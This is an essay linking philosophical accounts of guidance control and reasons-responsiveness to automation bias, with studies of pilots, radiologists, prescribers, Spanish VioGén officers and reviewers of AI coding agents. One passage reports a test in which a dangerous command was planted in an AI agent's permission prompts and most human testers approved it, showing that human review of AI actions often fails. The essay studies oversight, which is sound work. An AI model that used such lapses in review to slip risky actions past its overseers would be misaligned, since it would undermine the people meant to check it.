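# Automation bias as a test of whether operators stay receptive to reasons when AI recommends

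## Guidance control, automation bias and the question that joins them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers first described it among pilots on computerised flight decks, and later in medicine, where software now suggests diagnoses and prescriptions. Guidance control, a concept from the philosophy of moral responsibility, is the control people have over an action when it comes from their own way of deciding, and that way of deciding can recognise reasons and act on them.

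Guidance control and automation bias are both at issue when a machine recommends a decision and a person approves it. If people follow wrong advice with the contrary evidence in front of them, their way of deciding may no longer respond to reasons, and they may therefore have lost control of the decision. It is hard to tell whether the experiments support this worry, partly because the philosophical theory allows that people can make many mistakes and still be responsive to reasons.

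### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls the most influential version of its approach. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) introduces the idea with a driver who wants to turn right, signals and turns the wheel, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is faulty, and the car would have veered right even if he had tried to go another way. He could not have made the car go left, but he still steered it right in the ordinary manner, unlike someone who causes a swerve by sneezing or having a seizure. Fischer calls this guidance control. He calls the power to send the car somewhere else regulative control, and argues that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. He treats knowledge as a separate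 condition, so a person can be in full control of an action and still have an excuse because they didn't know what it would do.

In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) say that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from "the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". Fischer says he uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way", the kind of process that leads to the action, such as thinking a case through.

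Responsiveness to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise that a fact counts for or against an action. Reactivity is the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into action. A person can recognise a reason and still struggle to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go out, but finds it extremely difficult to do so.

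The word "moderately" means that the theory requires people to recognize reasons in an understandable pattern across a range of possible cases, but requires much less of how they react to those reasons. The word "own" rules out brainwashing and secret manipulation. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it.

Fischer and Ravizza chose the moderate standard over a stricter one, on which the mechanism would have to detect and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise. They rejected the stricter standard because many ordinary wrongdoers ignore sufficient reasons and are still responsible. So a single missed reason does not show a loss of guidance control. Anyone who wants to infer such a loss from people's errors in an experiment has to say what the same process would have done in other cases.

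### Why the theory assesses the mechanism

The reason for asking about mechanisms, rather than simply whether the person can respond to reasons, comes from a kind of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In the version that Fischer (2012) uses in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, a man named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Romney, the chip will make him decide to vote for Obama. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, and the chip only monitors him.

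Jones seems responsible for his vote. Yet with the chip installed, he would have voted for Obama whatever reasons anyone gave him against it, so a test of Jones himself would show that he was unresponsive to reasons. But his ordinary deliberation actually produced the vote, and it would have led him to a different choice if he had met good enough reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold fixed the kind of process, or mechanism, that actually operated and ask how it would behave in other circumstances. Some philosophers dislike this approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists several who have rebuilt the theory around agents' powers while trying to accommodate the cases that led Fischer and Ravizza to focus on mechanisms.

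A radiologist may be excellent at reading scans, but if her decisions on a given afternoon come from a habit of accepting whatever the software proposes, the mechanism to assess is that habit. Her general skill matters only to the extent that the habit lets her use it, for instance if she stops deferring to the software when something on the scan looks badly wrong.

The Jones case also helps to separate software that affects a decision from software that is only running at the time. Fischer defends the principle that a fact is irrelevant to whether someone is responsible for an action if it does not help to explain why they acted. A radiologist who reads the scan first, settles on "benign" and then finds that the software agrees is in much the same position as Jones with his idle chip. In automation bias, by contrast, the software's output, or the lack of an alert, helps to explain what the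 person did.

### From one mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners were demanding "meaningful human control" over these weapons without a detailed account of what that would be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the technical system as part of the decision-making mechanism through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons becomes a condition they call tracking, which requires the behaviour of the whole system, people and machinery together, to vary with the relevant moral reasons of human beings and the relevant facts in its surroundings. Ownership becomes tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately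 hold its effects against them. A human in the loop is not enough, since that person might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The reasons that the system tracks may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than those of the person at the controls. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, later built a framework for automated driving around the same ideal.

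### Automation bias, its two errors and complacency

Machines that advise a human decision-maker are far more common than weapons that select their own targets, which are the extreme case. A recommender is a machine that proposes a classification or an action, or raises an alert, while a person keeps formal authority over the decision. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and makes or approves the decision. A contrary reason is a fact available to the operator that counts against following the recommendation, or against relying on the absence of an alert.

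The classic definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports their definition as errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. Other researchers emphasize excessive trust. On their account, an operator may look at the evidence and still give the machine's cue more weight than it deserves. Both patterns count as automation bias here.

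The errors come in two forms. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation even though available evidence contradicts it, as when a driver follows a satnav instruction to turn left past a no-entry sign in plain view. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt, even though available evidence showed that action was needed. For example, a spell-checker doesn't underline "form" typed for "from", because both are words, so the writer sends the letter without the careful reading that would have caught the mistake.

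*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI decision support in clinics, describes clinicians' tendency to take a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance about the patient. Because a low score is itself an output, errors of omission and commission are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

Both definitions mention available evidence, so a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible when a person with the expertise of the role, making their best effort, could recognise that it contradicts the cue. They exclude data that the operator could reach only with unreasonable burden, and errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. This restriction makes automation bias interesting for a theory of control,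 because in every genuine case there was a reason that the operator could have been expected to find.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task needs, so that the operator catches fewer of its failures than under manual control. A driver is complacent if she lets her eyes wander with lane-keeping switched on and notices late that the car is drifting. Researchers have usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Roughly, complacency describes how someone watches a system and automation bias shows up in what they decide, but the two overlap considerably,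 especially when an operator never checks the system.

### The benign nodule

An example adapted from Jovchevski and colleagues shows how these ideas fit together. A recommender labels a nodule on a patient's lung scan benign. The radiologist can see that the nodule has spiculated edges, with fine spikes running into the surrounding tissue, and that the patient has a significant history of smoking. Both are well-established warning signs that ordinarily call for further investigation, but the radiologist discharges the patient without follow-up. Suppose the label is also wrong, which makes the discharge a commission error. If the software had instead left the nodule unmarked and the radiologist had overlooked it for that reason, the same discharge would have been an omission error.

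The case is invented but plausible. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

In the original example, the radiologist judges that the nodule is probably not benign but defers because she believes the system is the better authority. The adapted version leaves open what happened between the scan and the discharge, and the discharge letter would read the same in each of several cases. She may have read the label and looked no further, or seen the spikes but not recognized them as a warning. She may have thought "suspicious" and deferred anyway, as in the original, or she may have known the software's record on such nodules and concluded, after some thought, that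 its label outweighed what she saw. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the operator attends to it and follows the system regardless.

### Two questions about the radiologist

Whether the radiologist's own mechanism still responds to contrary reasons depends on how the process she used would have gone in other cases, such as a larger nodule or a patient who was coughing blood. The discharge alone cannot settle this, because a person can miss an occasional reason and still have guidance control. If she would have noticed such signs and ordered another scan, she has a capacity that failed her this time. If nothing on the scan or in the notes could have registered with her once the word "benign" was on the screen, there is a much stronger case that she lacked control of the decision.

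Another question is whether the system has become part of what makes the decision. The radiologist might weigh the label as she would a laboratory result or a colleague's remark. Or she and the software might now form one process and share the work of judging the nodule, which is how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have us see people and their machines.

Answering "yes" to either question does not answer the other. Suppose a radiologist's own judgement responds well to reasons, but in her department the software sorts every nodule and she studies closely only those it marks as doubtful. She reads these with care and overrules the software when she should. The software may still share in the decisions, because it determines which nodules get her attention.

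If the radiologist and the software do form a single mechanism, that mechanism may respond to reasons even when she does not. The software would have labelled many other nodules suspicious, and she would have called those patients back, so the pair behaves differently when the scan is different, even if she has not looked hard at a scan in months. But an alert radiologist who catches some of what the software misses could equally be part of a combined mechanism, so knowing that the two form one tells us little about whether she responds to reasons herself.

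To test whether the radiologist's own processing responds to reasons, researchers would keep the software's label at "benign" while making the scan look steadily more suspicious, and see whether she ever objects. To test whether the radiologist and software respond as a pair, they would change the scan in the same way but let the software relabel it as it normally would. A radiologist who never objects in the first test could still order the right follow-up every time in the second.

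## What an operator must be able to do to count as receptive to reasons

Whether the radiologist's mechanism still responds to contrary reasons depends on what she would have done with other scans. Judging her therefore requires a rule for which other scans count and how many of them she may get wrong. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for receptivity and reactivity provide such a rule.

### Receptivity and reactivity, clause by clause

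As Todd and Tognazzini set out the theory, a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism has to be regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones, and at least weakly reactive to reasons of any kind. It is regularly receptive if and only if it meets two conditions:

- There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, decides by the same kind of mechanism, and recognises that reason.
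- These scenarios form an understandable pattern.

A decision mechanism is weakly reactive if and only if, in at least one possible scenario, the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, decides by the same kind of mechanism, recognises the reason, and acts differently because of it.

Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. You would presumably have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, and that is enough to meet the first condition. Now suppose you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as too high. Todd and Tognazzini say we should conclude that you are not responsible for buying the ticket, unless you have some explanation for the difference.

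The requirement of a pattern is meant to exclude people who respond to reasons only in bizarre circumstances. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who would put the item back only if a teenager in the café next door were reading the novel *Ham on Rye*. Adding more situations like this would not satisfy the requirement. The philosopher McKenna, following Fischer and Ravizza, imagines someone whose willingness to help a man depends on whether the man is wearing a Yankees cap, has just sung a Beatles song or smells of garlic, and finds this no less perverse than a single odd trigger.

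To judge whether a pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane third party who interviews the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The interviewer allows for the agent's own values and beliefs, but the answers must be at least minimally grounded in reality. They should also show that the agent grasps how reasons compare, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one.

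Fischer and Ravizza do not require a pattern of reactivity because they regard it as "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Many commentators reject this claim. McKenna suggests that the theory could require more reactivity than a single scenario shows, but still less reactivity than receptivity.

The radiologist's case illustrates each clause. She discharged a patient whose nodule had spiculated edges, after the software had labelled it benign. The edges and the patient's smoking already gave her sufficient reason to order another scan. Other scenarios would also give her sufficient reason, such as one in which the nodule has doubled in size since last year. To count as receptive, she must decide in those scenarios by the same kind of mechanism, which may be just a habit of accepting labels. She must also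 recognise that the growth is enough to call for follow-up, which takes more than seeing that the nodule has grown.

One such scenario satisfies the first condition. She would fail the second if she would question the label on a nodule that had doubled in size but not on one that had tripled, unless she could explain the difference to the imaginary interviewer. For example, a change of scanner could have made her distrust the larger measurement. To be weakly reactive, she needs only one scenario in which she orders the scan because of what she has seen. Ordering it because a colleague insisted would not count, since she would not be acting on the reason she had recognised.

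### Tony's blind spot

Todd and Tognazzini think these conditions are met by someone they should exclude. In their example, Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. He can recognise that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and the same goes for everyone except you. He could never see your pain as a reason while deciding by the same mechanism, so it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring it. Yet he recognises plenty of reasons in other scenarios, and in at least one of them he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her, so his mechanism appears to be both regularly receptive and weakly reactive.

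Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a gap like Tony's is too odd to be part of an understandable pattern. But the pattern is a feature of the mechanism, so Tony would then lack control whenever he used it, even when he slapped Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. The theory is therefore wrong about one of the two slaps, with or without this reply.

One repair would be to claim that receptivity is also all of a piece, which would rule out a case like Tony's, but people do seem to have local blind spots. The same claim about reactivity is already unpopular, and Fischer himself has argued that the theory can survive without it.

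A more modest repair applies the claim only within a type of reason. If a friend can see that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong because it was a promise, he must be able to see the same about a promise to Jill. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing but think the problem would recur with types of reason. A different Tony might be unable to see anyone's pain as a reason, though he recognizes every other type. He would still meet the conditions, yet seem blameless when pain was the only reason against what he did.

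Todd and Tognazzini's preferred fix keeps regular receptivity and adds a requirement about the case at hand. There must be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises that reason. They call this receptivity to the actual reason. Tony has it when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you.

An operator who sees evidence when working alone, but misses it when a recommendation opposes it, is in a similar position to Tony. Suppose a radiologist picks out spiculated edges as reliably when she reads without software as when the software has marked the nodule as suspicious. When the software marks a nodule as benign, she doesn't see such edges as a warning. She knows what they mean, just as Tony knows that pain counts, but she has a blind spot in one kind of case. Her overall record could look excellent, because in most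 of her cases nothing opposes what she sees. But her blind spot includes the cases where the software has missed a cancer and only she could catch it.

The radiologist differs from Tony in two ways. Todd and Tognazzini stipulate that Tony cannot recognise your pain in any scenario, whereas an experiment could show only that she failed to recognise the spikes on the occasions tested. The label is also evidence about the nodule, so it makes some sense for her to give the spikes less weight when she sees the label, but much less sense for her to stop recognising them altogether.

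Requiring receptivity to the actual reason is useful here because it focuses on scans where the spikes and the wrong label appear together. But the requirement is very easy to meet. A radiologist meets it even if she would recognise the spikes under a "benign" label only one time in fifty. Anyone who finds that too lenient will want to know how often she would recognise them and how obvious they would have to be.

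### Three places where a reason can be lost

Tony knows that the slap will hurt you and fails to see that this counts against it. An operator may instead never notice the relevant fact, or may recognise the reason and do nothing about it. Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, separates these possibilities in a discussion of psychology experiments where seemingly minor features of a situation have large effects on how people behave. He describes three ways in which a situation might cut someone off from a reason:

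- It prevents them from becoming aware of the fact that provides the reason.
- They are aware of the fact, but it prevents them from recognising it as a reason.
- They recognise the reason, but it prevents them from reacting to it.

In an experiment by Darley and Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan passed a man slumped in an alleyway. Of the students in little hurry, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Some of the hurried students may not have noticed him. In Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to 450 volts. They could hardly have missed the screams, but they may not have seen the pain as a reason to stop, or they may have seen that they should stop and been unable to.

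In weak automation bias, the radiologist doesn't notice the spikes. In strong automation bias, she notices them but may still fail at either of the later points. She may also regard the spikes as a reason for another scan but think the label outweighs them. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern sufficient reasons, so in that case she has missed something only if the spikes were in fact sufficient reason for another scan.

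Warmke argues that a person can fail to notice a fact and still be receptive to reasons. If there were a gold bar behind the drywall in your bathroom, you would have a reason to dig it out, but failing to do so would not show a defect in your responsiveness to reasons. Similarly, if a large metal shield hid an injured man from you as you walked past, you would have an excuse for not helping, but only because you didn't know he was there. Your capacity to respond to reasons would be as good as ever, and Warmke sees no reason to treat less obvious "shields" differently. He assumes that the person is not to blame for being unaware, and he allows that someone who counts perception as part of reasons-responsiveness might disagree with him.

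The drywall and shield cases differ considerably from that of an operator who could have looked. The spikes are on the radiologist's screen or a click away. If she could not reasonably have found them, her error would not be automation bias. The label hides nothing from her, though it may draw her attention elsewhere or make a closer look seem pointless.

Perhaps she does look at the image but, with "benign" in mind, overlooks the edge of the nodule. Perception is hard to exclude from receptivity here, because noticing things is a large part of reading a scan. If her way of reading no longer picks up spikes when the label is reassuring, it has become less able to recognise reasons. Warmke's argument is convincing about facts a process cannot reach, like the gold bar, but much less convincing about facts the process exists to find.

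If she chooses not to open the image, that choice is an action, and Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to it. She had reasons to look, such as the smoking history in the notes. If she would have opened the image had the patient been coughing blood, or had the hospital sent round a warning that morning about missed cancers, then her way of deciding whether to look is receptive to reasons, and we can't assume that she is blameless for not knowing about the spikes. If nothing would have prompted her to look, the lack of receptivity lies in that earlier decision, even though she would have understood the spikes at once. Or she may have thought that she ought to check but, with forty scans still to read, not done it. Then she failed to act on a reason that she recognised, although she didn't see the spikes.

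### Varying the strength of the evidence

Researchers can test whether an operator's recognition follows an understandable pattern by keeping the wrong label fixed while strengthening the evidence against it. In an example with invented numbers, two radiologists read scans that show signs of cancer but are labelled "benign". The signs are faint on some scans, moderate on others and obvious on the rest. After each scan, the researchers ask the radiologist what she saw and whether it called for follow-up, to measure recognition separately from what she does next.

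| Share of cases in which she recognises the contrary evidence | Faint | Moderate | Glaring | Average with equal numbers of each | Average with 90% faint, 8% moderate, 2% glaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 10% | 30% | 90% | 43% | 13% |
| Radiologist B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The averages depend on the mix of scans. With equal numbers of each kind, A does twice as well as B. If nearly all the signs are faint, B does better than A, although she would miss four out of five obvious cancers.

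The slope, or how fast recognition rises with the strength of the evidence, is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza care about. A misses most faint signs, some of which may not be sufficient reason to overrule good software, but she becomes much more likely to object as the case against the label gets stronger. Their theory allows her to miss a glaring sign occasionally. B's recognition doesn't depend on how strong the reason is, and in that respect she resembles the concertgoer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

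Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give another reason to look at the slope. They argue that people can be more or less receptive, depending on how wide a range of reasons they are sensitive to and how intelligible the pattern is. In one of their examples, Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but would not see $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one, so he doesn't seem to grasp why the price matters. Larry, who has little spare money, thinks $1,000 is too much but is untroubled by $500. His pattern is less intelligible than it might be, but not plainly irrational. Radiologist A is more like Larry. She reliably sees evidence only when it is stronger than it should have to be, but stronger evidence does count for more with her.

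Coates and Swenson also treat reactivity as a matter of degree, measured by how different things would have to be for the person to react. In their example, Marcia, who is depressed, breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She would have left her flat for a fire or a million dollars, but for little else. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch a film he has seen many times, and he would have gone if what was on television had been slightly worse. Both are responsible, but Marcia is less so. On this view, a radiologist who would act only on glaring evidence is less responsible for missing a moderately clear abnormality than one who would have acted if the scan had been slightly clearer.

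The test should include healthy scans with correct labels, because if B also objects to 20% of those, she may be objecting at random. The researchers should also record whether she opened each image. A radiologist who opens one scan in five and reads it perfectly will also score 20% at every strength, and she would do very well in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview, since she knows why glaring signs matter more than faint ones. Her fault lies in how she chooses which scans to open. To find out whether that choice responds to reasons, the researchers would have to vary something she can see before opening a scan, such as the patient's notes. They would also have to decide how much time pressure and fatigue to build into the test, and philosophers disagree about which circumstances to hold fixed.

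### Acceptance rates in practice

Outside experiments, the most readily available measure is usually the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that operators approve. A very high rate can look like proof that they have stopped thinking. VioGén, a system that Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, uses a police questionnaire to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a partner or former partner for violence will be attacked again. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, a figure from a 2014 publication. It concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their agency to the system.

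The rate alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 scores in every 1,000 are wrong. An officer who spots and changes all 50 accepts 95% of the scores. An officer who changes 50 scores at random also accepts 95%, but on average she corrects only two or three of the wrong ones.

VioGén's rules make the figure harder to interpret. Officers may raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high is still recorded as accepting it. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, blames much of the acceptance on overwork and notes that officers must write an additional report to justify disagreeing. An officer who sees that a score is too low but accepts it to avoid writing the report has recognised a reason and failed to act on it. Her acceptance is counted the same as that of a colleague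 who never thought about the case.

The system's failures also do not settle what officers could recognise. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. This is troubling evidence about the scores, but it would show automation bias only if officers had contrary evidence available when they accepted them. Officials told the newspaper that police are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it, and that they accept its scores about 95% of the time. Both reports of the 95% figure predate the current system, VioGén-2, whose protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

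Programmers who work with AI coding agents accept even more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these actions are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything.

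Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would refuse it. Only 143 of them (13.6%) did. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the result is much better evidence about receptivity than the 97% figure, because every tester was shown a strong reason to refuse.

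It still doesn't give us a slope, since all the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Each tester saw only one, so we can't tell whether 143 people would have caught almost any such command and the other 910 none, or whether everyone would catch about one in seven. The difference matters because guidance control concerns each person's own mechanism. Some testers may also have seen the danger and clicked anyway because they knew they were in a study.

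A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers looked separately at 108 people who had reviewed at least two agents. They expected the shift to differ markedly between agents if one agent's code had improved. That comparison can't rule out that all the agents were improving together.

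The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they became less careful as they got used to the prompts, and that they sometimes skipped review altogether under deadline pressure. Their approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. Someone who habitually clicks through familiar prompts may still be receptive to reasons, provided that an unfamiliar and dangerous prompt would make them stop and read.

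## Commission errors: following a wrong recommendation against the evidence

Approval rates from real workplaces rarely show whether operators had good reason to refuse a recommendation. In experiments on commission errors, researchers usually create that reason by making the recommender wrong on chosen occasions and giving participants access to evidence against it. They then count how many people follow the recommendation anyway. Most of these experiments record only the final decision, so researchers can't determine whether someone missed the contrary evidence, saw it but didn't take it as a reason to refuse, or recognised the reason but failed to act on it. The few experiments that also recorded what people checked are much more informative.

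### Engine fires in the flight simulator

In one of the earliest demonstrations, Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), flight crews faced a simulated engine emergency with either a traditional paper checklist or an electronic one. According to Skitka's later report to NASA, *Automation*, the automated system indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. The best-known figures are that 75% of crews with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the traditional one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) repeats these figures without naming the researchers.

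Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to judge the aircraft's state from the checklist alone. If so, the crews never took in what the other instruments showed. The percentages are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because a crew that read every dial and then decided to trust the checklist would have shut down the same engine. A quarter of the crews with paper checklists also got it wrong, so the emergency was confusing even without the automation.

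Pilots' own explanations don't settle the matter either. Aviation Today describes pilots who obeyed a false fire message and later said that such a message was not sufficient grounds for acting. They could state the right standard, so they would do well with Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer, but they hadn't applied it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot with such a false memory may sincerely believe that the instruments confirmed the warning.

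### Wrong instructions with the gauges in view

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple simulator with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. For half of them, the aid monitored the system, announced events and recommended which button to press. On six occasions, the gauges or the map contradicted its recommendation. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

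On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one of the 39 students in the analysis resisted all six, and 23.1% followed every one. Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more of them.

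The gauges were on the screen throughout, but the experiment didn't track where students looked. Skitka used written scenarios to find out whether people don't check other evidence, or check it but discount it. In one, based on the engine emergency, she told 70 students what the computer recommended, what the gauges indicated and how reliable each source was, then asked which engine they would shut down. Over 18 choices, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed the more reliable source. Two more studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, also found no general preference. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges.

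The scenarios show that people can weigh contrary evidence sensibly when someone puts it in front of them. But reading about a conflict, with percentages attached, is very different from dealing with one while steering. The students in the simulator could still have seen the gauges and discounted them. The average also doesn't show that some people in the engine scenario consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

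Skitka also found evidence that trust in the machine may not fully explain these errors. In the reactor scenario, people tended to follow whichever source supported a shutdown, whether the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid's wrong recommendations were always to press something, while the gauges generally indicated that students should do nothing or something else. Some of the students' errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt, which could have led them to follow a wrong instruction from a person as well.

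### False alerts in electronic prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. In three of the nine cases, the prescribing software raised a false alert about a medicine that was safe for the patient. The evidence against the alert was in a standard Australian drug reference, which the students could open directly from the alert. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and rely on it if the two disagreed.

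Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases with a false alert. When they worked without any alerts, they left out a comparable safe medicine in only 7.4% of cases. Every student worked under both conditions, so this is good evidence that the alerts caused most of the errors. (The students also missed more genuine prescribing errors when the software failed to flag them.)

Lyell and colleagues don't report who opened the drug reference. Some students clearly did, because those who overrode a false alert often cited it, with comments such as "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". A student who obeyed a false alert may never have opened the reference, may have read the entry without seeing that it contradicted the alert, or may have seen the contradiction and dropped the medicine anyway because that felt cautious.

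The students' limited knowledge makes their commission errors harder to interpret. Without alerts, they missed 49.1% of the genuine prescribing errors, so many would have struggled to judge an alert from memory. But they had a reference to check, which makes limited knowledge less of an excuse. They also didn't obey every alert, and overrode correct ones in 8.3% of cases.

### What people had checked before they followed the aid

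Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came much closer to showing at what point people lose a reason. Their simulator hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, then displayed it for ten seconds, so the click log shows which readings each person had opened before deciding.

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, and the participant then had to choose a repair. Each fault had its own symptoms, and people could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. For the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and see what happened. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

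In the first experiment, 42 engineering students used the aid and 14 worked without it. All had completed a four-and-a-half-hour training session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers warned those with the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

Of the 42 students, 18 ordered the repair that the wrong diagnosis called for. In the group without the aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the evidence was clear enough for people who had to find the fault themselves. In earlier experiments with a similar task, most people who made this mistake had not checked the diagnosis properly, but here 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed.

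Manzey and colleagues then compared how long people spent on each reading. While the aid was working correctly, people who would later catch its error spent about as long as those who would miss it. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as if they had noticed that something didn't fit, while the others continued at their usual pace.

This suggested that some participants had opened the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the participant had checked and what those readings had shown.

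Only 11 of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis this time, and nine of them were in the half of the group that had not already seen the aid fail in the session. Six of the 11 had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed he had opened both. Only the fifth knew about all the contradictory information, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid.

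| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Opened none or only some of the necessary readings | Opened all the necessary readings | Could report the contradiction after a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 | Not tested |
| Second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Manzey and colleagues group people who opened no readings with people who opened only some of the necessary ones. Partial checks were probably more common, because participants generally opened over 90% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly.

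### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something but don't notice it because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode but still made errors about the mode.

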